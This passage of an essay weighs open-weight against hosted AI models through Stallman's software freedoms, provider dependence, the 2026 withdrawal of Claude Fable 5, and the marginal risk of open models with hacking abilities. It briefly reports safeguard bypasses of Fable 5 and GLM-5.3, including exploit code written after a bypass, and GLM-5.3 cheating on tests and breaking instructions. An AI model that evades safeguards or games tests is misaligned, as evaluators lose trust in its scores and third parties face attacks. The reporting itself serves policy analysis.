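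Schneier agrees with the Initiative that models built on private data need a name, and suggests "open weights". Mozilla avoids having to choose a name by treating openness as a gradient and considering each component separately. In Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, published in August 2026, Mark Surman describes this framework, which grew out of a 2024 meeting of more than forty researchers, developers and policy experts. Under it, the hospital's model would be open in its weights and code and closed in its data. The framework deliberately doesn't recommend one correct level of openness. It works well for describing a release, but a user can't learn from it whether she needs the missing component to control the model.

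Stallman has become more specific about what makes a model free. In an August 2023 email, Stallman (2023) saw no need to decide whether models are data or something more like executables. He wrote that they are certainly "part of the control over the system's behavior" and so should have a free licence. In August 2026 he told Hall, in *The FOSS Force Interview With Richard Stallman*, that he had recently heard of one language model, which he didn't name, that seemed to be "released with freedom, including the training inputs", and that he would call it free if this proved true.

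None of these people or organisations has said that the hospital should publish its patients' scans. Their disagreement matters more for developers that could publish their data but prefer not to, since those developers can still meet the Initiative's definition.

### Two models and the four freedoms

Llama 3.1 is an open-weight model, and Olmo 2 is one of the few language models whose developer also published the training data and code. The table compares the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, with the largest version of Olmo 2, which has 32 billion.

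| | Llama 3.1 | Olmo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Run it for any purpose (0) | No, because the licence forbids some uses and the largest companies need Meta's permission | Yes |
| Study it (1) | In part, from the weights and the model's internal activity | Yes, with the data, the code and versions saved during training |
| Change it (1) | By fine-tuning or editing the weights | By the same methods, or by retraining with different data |
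| Share copies (2) | Yes, on Meta's terms | Yes |
| Share changed versions (3) | Yes, on Meta's terms | Yes |
| Computing to fine-tune on 10 million tokens | About $34 | About $3 |
| Computing to retrain from scratch | About $51 million, with substitute data | About $1.6 million |

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the openness of a release, which depends on its licences, from its completeness, which depends on how many of the components people receive. Llama 3.1 falls short on both. If Meta removed every restriction in the licence, Llama's users would have freedoms 0, 2 and 3, but still only part of freedom 1, because they would not have all the components.

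Olmo's position is less secure than the table suggests. Much of its training data comes from web pages whose writers mostly never gave permission to change and republish them. Ai2 can license its collection but not the pages in it. If the Free Software Foundation means literally that all training data must carry the four freedoms, Olmo probably doesn't qualify. A contributor to *Training data access*, another discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, guessed that requiring fully open data would exclude 99 percent of existing models, and preferred something close to "open access", which would let people obtain the data without necessarily having every right over it.

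That compromise fits the argument from control fairly well. Someone who wants to know what Olmo was trained on, or to retrain it without certain pages, needs a copy of the data much more than a right to sell it. But if she can't lawfully pass her edited data on, the next person has to assemble it again, which weakens freedom 3.

The costs in the table are rough estimates. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. This version of Olmo 2 has 32 billion weights, and Ai2 trained it on about 6 trillion tokens. That comes to 6 × 32 billion × 6 trillion, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training takes 800,000 chip-hours and costs $1.6 million. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1, and the same calculation gives roughly 25 million chip-hours. These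 figures cover one successful run and exclude salaries, failed experiments, data preparation and the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

### Who can afford to retrain

One of Schneier's readers asked, "How useful is Open Source if you can't run the compiler?" Almost none of Olmo's users can spend $1.6 million to retrain it, so they may seem to have no more control than people who have only the weights.

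Stallman said that users who can't program can hire someone who can. This works less well for a trained model, because a small business can pay a programmer for a week but can't afford to rent 800,000 hours of computing. Collective control helps more, because if a university retrains Olmo without a set of pirated books and publishes the result, everyone else can use it. A thousand organisations that wanted the same change could split the cost at $1,600 each. If they object only to data that Ai2 used in the last tenth of the training, they can restart from a saved version for about $160,000 in total.

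Users of Llama 3.1 can't do this, however much money they have. A group with $51 million would still have to collect trillions of tokens of its own, and the result would be a new model. Debian's rationale calls such a model a mimic of the original. The Initiative's definition accepts a "substantially equivalent" system, which may be enough for a company that wants a similar tool but not for someone who wants to know why the original model behaves as it does.

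The price of computing may also fall. One programmer in the LWN discussion admitted that published data currently made no practical difference, because he could neither store it nor pay to train on it. He still thought it wrong to ignore freedoms he might be able to use later. That possibility is lost for good if the developer deletes the data instead of publishing it.

High costs and secret data both stop users from retraining a model, but only the secrecy gives the developer power over them. Ai2 publishes Olmo's training data, and the price of chips gives it no power over Olmo's users. Meta keeps Llama's training data secret, so it can rerun the training with one thing changed and its users can't, however rich they are. The argument from users' control is an objection to developers having such power over users, so it gives users a claim to the data but not to free computing.

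### What the freedom argument asks for

If the argument applies to models, anyone who distributes a model should give recipients what the developer has for studying and changing it, along with permission to use, change and share it. That means the weights in the form the developer works with, the training code and settings, and the training data. When privacy or the law prevents a developer from sharing some of the data, the developer should describe that data well enough for others to find a substitute and admit that users' control is incomplete.

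These demands aren't equally urgent. Permission and usable weights give most people nearly all the control they will ever use. They also remove the powers Stallman complained about most, since a developer can't alter or erase a copy on somebody else's computer. A developer who withholds the training data keeps a smaller power, to make changes and discover facts that nobody else can. On the republican view, domination is a matter of degree, so withholding data from people who have the weights is usually a lesser wrong than refusing them permission to change the model. Withholding it is more serious when a court or a hospital relies on the model and nobody outside the company can find out what it was trained on.

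As with programs, a developer that never distributes its model doesn't have to provide any of this under the argument. The Free Software Foundation has sought freedom for users of such models on other grounds. According to Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*, in March 2026 it urged Anthropic and other developers that train on huge amounts of text from the internet to provide their models to users "in freedom". It added that if it joined a lawsuit and found that a developer had violated its copyright and licence, it would ask for users' freedom as compensation. That obligation would be to the people whose work was used to train the model, so a developer that trained only on its own text wouldn't have it.

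## Dependence on model providers and concentrated power

Most people who use AI have no copy of a model, so a duty to provide weights and training data with every copy does not help them. Stallman has a separate objection to relying on someone else's server. He developed that objection with services such as online translation and photo editing in mind.

### When someone else's server does your computing

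In *Who Does That Server Really Serve?*, Stallman uses "service as a software substitute" to mean doing your own computing on someone else's server. To decide whether a task is your own computing, he supposes you have free copies of all the software it needs, all the data, and computers as powerful as you like. If you could then finish the task without contacting anyone else's computer, it is your own computing and you deserve to control it. Translating a letter passes this test, but buying shoes online doesn't, because the shop has to take part. He says searching the web isn't your own computing either, because somebody else collected the pages.

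Most uses of a language model pass the test, because a person with the weights and enough machines could draft a contract or correct a program without anyone else's help. In his 2023 email about language models, Stallman put secret models that people can reach only through a server in this category. If a chatbot also looks up train times, the lookup is not the user's own computing, though the rest of its work is.

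Users of such a server must send their data to its operator to get an answer, which gives the operator the same access that spyware would. The operator can also change the software whenever it likes, as it could through a back door. Stallman therefore considers the service equivalent to a proprietary program with spyware and a back door. Publishing the server's source code gives freedom only to the operator. The worry about data is realistic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company requires 30-day retention of customers' data for its Claude Fable 5 model, so that it can investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. That is a good reason, but customers have no say in whether it is sufficient.

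IanKelling (2021), in *GitHub is my copilot*, applied Stallman's term to an AI tool that completes programmers' code. The LWN reader pabs replied that the tool was also a real service, because he couldn't afford the machines to train it even if it were entirely free. Stallman's test rules out this reply because the test assumes that the user has all the computers she needs. He says that people who use a server because they can't get a suitable computer have still lost control. He is right about who has control, but his advice is less convincing. He tells people with no free program for a task to do without and help write one, which is too slow for someone who needs to understand a doctor's letter in a foreign language tonight.

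Stallman makes an exception for rented machines. If the customer decides what software the machine runs, he counts it as hers, even if it stands in somebody else's building. For models this gives four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who can stop or change the model | What the user can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's server | The developer, or a government that can give it orders | Switch to a different model |
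| Another company's server running published weights | That company | Use the same model through a rival company |
| A rented machine with the user's own copy | The landlord can switch the machine off | Move the copy to another machine |
| The user's own machine and copy | Nobody, from a distance | Nothing needed |

Stallman objects to the first two arrangements and accepts the last two. But the biggest improvement for most users is the move from the first to the second, which lets them leave the company and keep the model.

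### Three options for a developer

A company that trains a new model can keep it for its own use, publish it with the four freedoms, or sell access through its servers. Stallman holds that private use wrongs nobody and that doing people's computing on a server causes the same injustices as a nonfree program. Together these views imply that publishing the model is good, keeping it private is acceptable, and selling access is wrong even if the customers are satisfied.

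The ranking is hard to accept when the model is dangerous. Suppose a laboratory trains a model that is excellent at finding flaws in software. Hospitals could use it to repair their systems, and thieves could use it to break into them. If the laboratory keeps the model private, hospitals can't use it. If it publishes the weights, thieves can use it too. If it sells access and checks its customers, it can serve hospitals and turn away many thieves. Yet only selling access is supposed to wrong the model's users. A hospital's head of security who knows the terms and has no better offer would surely rather buy access than have the laboratory withhold the model to respect her freedom.

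Stallman could reply that he is describing what a company owes its users, and that other people's safety may matter more. This is reasonable, but the laboratory can then no longer rely on the ranking to decide what to do. A better reply is that each purchase rewards the company and helps it bring more people under its power, so the security chief's decision may harm others even if it suits her. But this objection is about how much power the company is gathering, and it would need evidence about the company's size and its rivals.

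The weaker premise defended earlier is that it is unjust to hold power over people who haven't freely accepted it or can't readily escape it. This premise has the more believable implication that selling access wrongs only some customers. A student who asks a chatbot about photosynthesis can ask a rival chatbot tomorrow, but a company that has spent a year adapting its work to one model may find it very hard to leave.

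### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, and only a few cyber defence partners received Mythos. On the afternoon of 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everybody within hours. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the practical effect a "global kill switch" and says the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

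The government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. For one flaw, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, considered this serious and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the bypass narrow. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

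The episode is weak evidence of dependence, because customers had used Fable for only three days, so few can have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. It is good evidence of power, since a firm that moved its work to Fable on Wednesday lost access to the model on Friday through no fault of its own. A firm running downloaded weights could not have lost them that way.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day, but Mythos went back only to American organisations that the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Before Fable returned, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When the filter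 blocks a request, the service notifies the user and sends the request to an older model.

The new filter also illustrates the security advantage of hosting, since Anthropic changed the safeguards for every customer in under three weeks. But Anthropic could protect strangers this way only because it has the power to make the model less useful to honest programmers without asking them.

On the republican view, this power is less objectionable if somebody effectively controls how it is used. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Rozenshtein explains that the department can impose such a requirement by letter, without public consultation. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it follows a transparent process set out in law. Officials could still take a model away from its users under such a process, but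 not at will.

Foreign users have less protection, because they can't vote for the government that gives the orders. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded to the withdrawal by saying that "it is never a good idea to have one option" (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). But adding a second American supplier may not help much. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers at the same government's request.

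A second supplier gives much less protection if one government can shut off both. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two suppliers has an independent 2 percent chance of failing in a given year. The chance that both fail is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 percent. If there is also a 1 percent chance that one government shuts off both, the total rises to about 1.04 percent, which is 26 times as high. Adding a third supplier in the same country would hardly reduce it.

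### Retired models

A provider can withdraw a model without any government order. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it after some subscribers complained. It removed the model again on 13 February 2026, with 15 days' notice, although programmers could still use it through the API. OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which is probably still hundreds of thousands of people. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) reports that some had learned the model's quirks, built their working routines around it, and regarded the choice of model as a matter of principle.

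Businesses that build products on a hosted model also have less freedom to put off upgrades than users of ordinary software. Programmers often ignore a warning that part of a software library is obsolete, because the version they have keeps working. But *When the Model Retires* (2026) points out that when a provider retires a model, every request to it fails from the shutdown date. The company Tursio had to replace one OpenAI model with a year's notice and the next with three months' notice, and had to rework its prompts each time.

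Keeping a model available costs money, so providers have a reason to retire old ones. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that retirement harms users who value a particular model. It promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, but it didn't promise to publish them. Former users therefore can't use a retired Claude model even though it still exists. Their complaint is unusually strong because Anthropic no longer earns money by selling them access. The company may still have good reasons not to publish the weights, such as the risk of misuse or of helping competitors.

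Customers who have improved a hosted model can also lose their own work. Stallman argues that people who modify a model on somebody's platform must be able to copy their version to another one, because otherwise they are "in effect prisoners of that server". This would be a large concession for a provider, because a fine-tuned version is of little use without the weights it started from. To let customers take their improvements elsewhere, the provider would have to let them take the model too.

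### Who holds the off switch

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a group of experts two months to advise on stronger AI safety laws. One proposal would make companies build an emergency shutoff, or "kill switch", for their most advanced models. *The FSF's Warning on AI Kill Switches* (Hall, 2026) reports the response of Greg Farough, campaigns manager at the Free Software Foundation. Farough objected to leaving the switch with the companies, though not to the switch itself. He warned against "centralization of power over our computing" and said that people couldn't trust even a well-intentioned independent body to verify the switch. Hall takes him to mean that only the user should be able to operate it. By November the experts had reported and Newsom was promoting the idea of a kill switch, according to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic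 releases* (Johnson, 2026).

Giving the user a shutdown switch makes sense if a model malfunctions on her own computer. It doesn't protect against a user who is breaking into a hospital, because he doesn't want to stop. Hall's version therefore works only when the user is the person in danger. Farough's warning about centralisation is harder to dismiss, especially after June. But much of it could be addressed without giving every user a switch, for instance by requiring a judge's approval within a few days of any shutdown and publishing the reasons.

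### Keeping power out of a few hands

Many advocates of open models worry less about individual users than about society as a whole. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues discussed this argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), though they were wary of releasing the most capable models. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Capable models give economic and political power to whoever controls them.
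2. If a few companies or governments control all such models, everyone else needs their permission to use one.
3. Published weights let other people use capable models without that permission.
4. It is bad for so few to have so much power over everyone else, even while they use it well.

This argument applies to people who never use AI. It also applies to a case that Stallman's ranking leaves out, in which a company keeps its strongest model to itself and uses it to outcompete firms in one industry after another. Such a company would have wronged no one by Stallman's standard, because it distributes nothing and does nobody else's computing, but it may have more power than any company that sells access.

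Companies can also use control of one service to pressure customers into accepting another. In *The real-life risks of relying on proprietary software*, Kooyman (2026) complains that Google has told schools they will lose access to its search engine if they refuse its AI for their students. A school with another good search engine and a model of its own could ignore the threat.

However, the argument doesn't give every developer a duty to publish. People need a good enough model that nobody can take away, and a few developers can supply that for everyone. Similarly, a town needs a doctor, but no particular resident has to study medicine. The argument is a good reason to praise those who publish, and perhaps to pay them. It is a reason to blame a company for withholding its model only if that model is far ahead of every published one and people can't do without it.

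### The owners of the hardware

An obvious objection to the third premise is that weights are useless without computers to run them. Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75 percent of the world's computing capacity. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that no other country comes close enough in data centres or chips to make the Trump administration think twice. Chopra and Dexter praised software for separating control of technology from control of expensive machines, but the largest models partly reconnect the two.

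Publishing weights could even widen the gap. If a laboratory releases a model that can do a programmer's work, a student may be able to run one copy while a cloud company runs 100,000, so the company gains far more from the same file.

The best reply is that computing is easier to replace than a model. If a cloud provider doubles its prices, a customer using a model with published weights can move her copy to another data centre and keep the same instructions and fine-tuning. She can run smaller models on her own hardware. Publishing weights therefore spreads control over models more widely than the wealth they produce, because hardware owners will still collect much of the money but can't decide what a customer's model refuses or when it is retired.

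### Depending on whoever trains the next model

A downloaded model stays the same while newer models surpass it. Very few users could afford to train a successor to a leading model, so they depend on the developer to release another one. Meta has shown that a developer can change its mind about doing so.

This developer is now often Chinese, and Hedlin fears that if the United States gives up this market, Chinese developers will supply the rest of the world with less safe models. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba are separate companies, but the Chinese government could order all three to stop publishing, just as the US government restricted Anthropic and OpenAI in the same month. A buyer who leaves American providers to escape US government orders may therefore come to depend on the Chinese government's permission.

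The two kinds of dependence are not equally bad, though. Beijing could prevent the next release, but it couldn't withdraw or alter the weights that a Canadian hospital already has, or read the hospital's requests. Leicht said that Chinese models are an attractive back-up for some purposes, and that people can use the open ones "with relatively little risk". Some risk remains, since nobody can rule out a fault that a developer has hidden in the weights. The hospital would do best to use whichever hosted model works well and keep a tested open one in reserve, so that no single government can remove both at once.

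A developer who stops giving models away also hasn't taken anything from anyone. This reply is weaker where competition forces people to keep up. A translation agency may be free to keep using last year's model, but it will lose its customers if its rivals have something much better.

### Who pays for open models

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argues that governments may end up providing open models. This is plausible because anyone can run published weights and sell access to them, so the developer may struggle to earn back the cost of training. Hedlin notes that some open-weight laboratories already have trouble raising money for this reason. He wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards. If companies stop paying for open models and governments take over, a policy meant to spread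 power could let governments decide which ones exist.

But paying for a model doesn't give a government the same power as hosting it. Once the weights are public, ministers can't cut off a newspaper that uses them to investigate the ministry. Under Hedlin's plan the government would pay only on delivery and own no part of the laboratories. Several governments could also fund separate models, as Switzerland's Apertus suggests. A government that pays for most open models could still set standards that require them to avoid subjects it dislikes. Users could at least try to train this out, because they would have the weights.

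### The complaint that fits models best

Stallman's complaint about developers' power to withdraw or alter a program applies more strongly to hosted models than to many of the programs he had in mind. The maker of an offline photo editor usually can't remove it from a customer's computer, but a provider can withdraw a hosted model simply by no longer running it. The remedy is fairly modest, since most users need only the weights and permission to run and change them.

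Where publishing the weights would be too dangerous, a provider could still give up some of this power. It could promise not to change a version that customers rely on, or deposit the weights with a trustee who would keep the model running after the company retires it. Stallman thinks little of such contracts, because customers often can't detect a breach or afford to sue. His objection holds for most individuals, but less so for a public body with its own lawyers and auditors. For example, a court that relied on a model's summary of the evidence could require that the same model be available if the case is appealed two years later.

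## Harm to third parties from models that anyone can adapt

The argument from users' control starts from the idea that free people control their own lives, so it supports a court that gains control over its own work by running its own copy of a model. It doesn't support a thief who uses a copy to attack a hospital, because the thief takes control of the hospital's work and interferes with other people's lives.

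John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce an adult only "to prevent harm to others", and never just for the adult's own good. By this standard, nobody may stop a novelist from fine-tuning a model to praise everything she writes, even though the praise will probably make her writing worse. Society may stop someone from fine-tuning a model to empty other people's bank accounts, because that harms others.

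Mill thought that society should not ban everything that could hurt someone. If people bought poison only to commit murder, he wrote, it would be right to forbid its sale, but people also buy it for innocent purposes. He thought that requiring a doctor's certificate would make poison too hard to get. He preferred that the seller record each buyer's name, address and purpose, so that the police could trace a poisoner afterwards.

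A company that hosts a model can keep a register of this kind, but one that publishes the weights can't, because anyone with the file can give copies to others. Mill's compromise therefore isn't available for open weights, and the developer must either supply everyone without a record or not publish.

A thief who uses a model to steal certainly deserves most of the blame, but the developer who released it may share some if the theft was easy to foresee. Suppose a locksmith makes a key that opens every door in town and posts a copy through every letterbox. He hasn't burgled anyone, and nearly all his neighbours will use the key only when they lock themselves out, but he could easily have foreseen the burglaries.

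The developer of a dangerous model has to worry about even one bad user, and the chance of having one follows the same formula as the chance that at least one of Raymond's many readers finds a bug. If each person who downloads a model has an independent one-in-a-million chance of attempting a serious attack with it, the chance that at least one of *n* people does so is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ. That is about 10 percent for 100,000 people, 63 percent for a million and over 99 percent for five million.

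### Four claimed differences from ordinary programs

All of this applies to any dangerous tool. People who want models treated more strictly than programs usually point to how general models are, how little skill they require, the scale at which they can work, and the fact that nobody can recall them.

An ordinary program does a limited range of things, so its author can usually guess how people might misuse it. A model's developer can't list everything the model can do. Programming languages are also general, and people have used C to write viruses as well as banking systems and games. Nobody blames the designer of C for the viruses, but C, unlike a model, supplies none of the knowledge needed to write one.

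Developers train some dangerous abilities into models deliberately, rather than producing them as a by-product of generality. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai trained its GLM-5.3 model to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. A developer that trains a model for a particular ability can hardly claim that the ability was unforeseeable.

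Good evidence supports the claim about skill. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that in 2023 the best models could do security tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience, and that by 2025 they had started to complete tasks that usually require ten years' experience. It also found that models now outperform PhD-level experts at solving problems that arise in laboratory work. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets the agencies as believing that nobody can now restrict these abilities to well-meaning people.

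Unskilled attackers already existed, though. Since the 1990s, teenagers have downloaded and run attacks they couldn't have written themselves. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, from April 2026, points out that besides the weights, an attacker needs enough computing power to run the model and software that gives it suitable tools. These are real obstacles for a teenager, but much smaller ones for a criminal gang with money.

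Automated attacks aren't new either. Robert Morris's program disabled thousands of computers in 1988 without further help from him, but it tried the same few tricks everywhere, while a model can adapt to each victim. Ransomware criminals have used AI in attacks on an estimated 62 organisations, with people approving the steps, according to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026). Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reports that Google has seen both criminals and more organised groups use teams of AI agents to speed up their break-ins. These cases support the claim about scale, but they don't show that open weights are to blame. Smith and colleagues cite findings that people also misuse proprietary models at scale, and that many harms come less from openness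 than from how capable and widely available a model is.

Nobody can recall a published model, or stop the people who download it from removing its built-in safeguards. Published programs can't be recalled either, so this is a difference between open and hosted models, rather than between models and software. Being unable to recall a model matters more for some dangers than for others. A model that is good at breaking into today's software becomes less dangerous as people fix the flaws it can find, but a model that helps someone make a pathogen doesn't become safer in the same way, because nobody can patch human bodies as they patch software.

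Of the four differences, the reduced need for skill seems the most important. If only a few hundred experts could misuse a model, its generality and permanence would matter much less, and most of those experts could do harm without it.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the harm the release adds to what would have happened without it. This risk can be small even if the model is dangerous. For example, a model's ability to write a convincing scam email shows little about the marginal risk of releasing it, because criminals could already write such emails themselves or use another model.

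Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this comparison central to the debate with *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to identify a particular threat, describe the risk and defences that exist without open models, show how much risk open models add, and consider how easily society could defend itself against that added risk. Most of the earlier studies they examined skipped some of these steps, so they concluded that the evidence was insufficient to judge the added risk. Their criticism of those studies was fair, but it isn't evidence about the far more capable models of 2026.

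Suppose an open model would cause $10 million of harm a month for five years, or $600 million in total. If another developer would publish an equal model in six months anyway, the first release accounts for only six months of harm, or $60 million.

The benefits need the same discount, although advocates of release often discount only the harm. If the model would also bring $30 million of benefits a month, the first release accounts for $180 million, not $1.8 billion. When harm and benefit both arrive at a steady rate, the discount doesn't change which is larger.

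Harm may not arrive at a steady rate, however. Suppose a closed model has just learned to find a certain kind of flaw, and defenders with access to it need a year to repair the flaws. An open model with the same ability would do $24 million of harm a month at the start of that year, and $2 million less each month as the repairs proceed. If somebody publishes such a model after four months, the harm starts at $16 million a month and falls to nothing over the remaining eight months, for a total of ½ × 8 × $16 million = $64 million. If the first such model appears after ten months, the total is ½ × 2 × $4 million = $4 million. The earlier release again adds $60 million, but this time a six-month delay would have prevented nearly all the harm.

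### When every developer reasons this way

A developer who says that somebody else will soon publish an equal model may be right, but if several developers say it, each is relying on the others to make it true. Suppose three companies could each publish a dangerous model, and if none of them did, the world would have three years without one. Each expects a rival to publish within six months, so each holds itself responsible for at most six months of harm. Together they cause three years of harm, and nobody accepts responsibility for the remaining two and a half years.

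The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar problem in 1984. In his example, two people shoot the same man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, yet it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the harm would have happened without it.

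The baseline also rises with each release. CAISI, the American testing centre, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was better at developing attacks than GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for hacking in June 2026. GLM-5.3 followed in August, and Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. If each developer compares its model only with the best one already available, each increase in risk may look small. But twelve releases that each raise the risk by 10 percent would more than triple it (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1).

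Hedlin applies the same argument to countries when he warns that Chinese models would fill the gap left by an American ban. This is a good reason for a country not to act alone, but it doesn't show that a shared limit would be pointless. Hedlin himself thinks the two countries could agree on safety standards more easily if both published leading models.

A developer that says it regrets its rivals' releases, but would keep publishing its own models even if they stopped, is using those releases as an excuse.

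### How far open models trail in hacking

Most public measurements concern hacking, because evaluators can test it safely on their own computers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that recent open models match the closed models of four to seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI measured a gap of six to ten months.

AISI gave the models 70 separate tasks, with five attempts at each. Eighteen suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight needed an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind the best closed models.

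In a second test, the models had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released nearly seven months earlier. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled. A run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Claude model.

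The simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds in them might fail against a well-run bank. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try to get the most out of them. AISI sells no models, though looking for threats is part of its job. Its result agrees with a separate assessment by CAISI, which found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an index that Epoch AI compiled to estimate a slightly longer lag for the newer GLM-5.3.

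This gap measures how long defenders have to use a closed model before attackers can download something similar, not how much harm one open release adds. The added harm depends on how long another open model would have taken to match it, which may be much less than six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out about three months after GLM-5.3's, and its early test results suggested that it might be better at this kind of work. By that comparison, Z.ai is responsible for about three months of whatever harm GLM-5.3 does, unless Moonshot published partly because Z.ai had.

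### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss in August 2025, along with its risk assessment, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The company assumed that somebody would alter the models after release, so its researchers made the larger model, which has about 120 billion weights, as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They tested both that version and the original.

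Even the altered version did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged below its "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with other open models, it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but didn't advance the state of the art by much. OpenAI cited these results in deciding to publish.

OpenAI sensibly tested the most dangerous version of gpt-oss that its experts could produce, because tests of the unaltered model would have shown little about what a determined criminal could do. But OpenAI wanted to release the model, set the danger level itself and ran most of the tests. It also compared gpt-oss with existing open models, a baseline that rises with every release because the next developer could compare its own model with gpt-oss.

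### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3 and its critics

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic on 29 September 2026, reports that GLM-5.3, another developer's model, can build a complete cyberattack without human help. Anthropic had said the same in April about its own Claude Mythos Preview, and had given that model only to selected defenders.

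Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that, on known bugs in part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 tasks involving other open source projects, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 percent and Mythos Preview in 6. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Both models failed in most attempts, but an attacker can usually try again.

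Anthropic's researchers also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple methods that failed against Claude models. They concluded that the model makes malicious attackers considerably more capable, and acknowledged that it can help defenders too.

Anthropic sells hosted models, and GLM-5.3 competes with them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in July that the company had never called for a ban, and called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good", according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*. Jensen Huang wants more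 open American models, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). He also has an interest in the dispute, because he runs Nvidia, which sells the chips people need to run them.

These interests matter less than one might expect in judging what GLM-5.3 can do. Z.ai had its own reasons to boast when it reported in August that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws. But when a company and its competitor agree about a product's abilities, they are probably right. CAISI also considers GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the testing firm Irregular saw the model succeed in multi-stage attacks but break instructions in separate tests. Scores from tests in which a model can cheat may overstate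 its abilities.

The critics mostly doubt that these abilities have done much damage. Nathan Lambert, who has helped build open models, wrote in early autumn that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month and little had changed. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April. Researchers then disclosed one critical flaw after another in widely used software, in what people called Black October. Lambert says he largely stands by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), but he is nervous about it and says "fine" may not be the right word for the expensive changes ahead. He still stresses that finding a flaw is only one step towards hurting somebody.

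The events of October are weak evidence against open models. The most serious flaw was in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that researchers found it with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, in order to repair it. But the lack of a visible disaster is also weak evidence that open models are safe, because attackers rarely say which model they used and victims often take months to discover a break-in.

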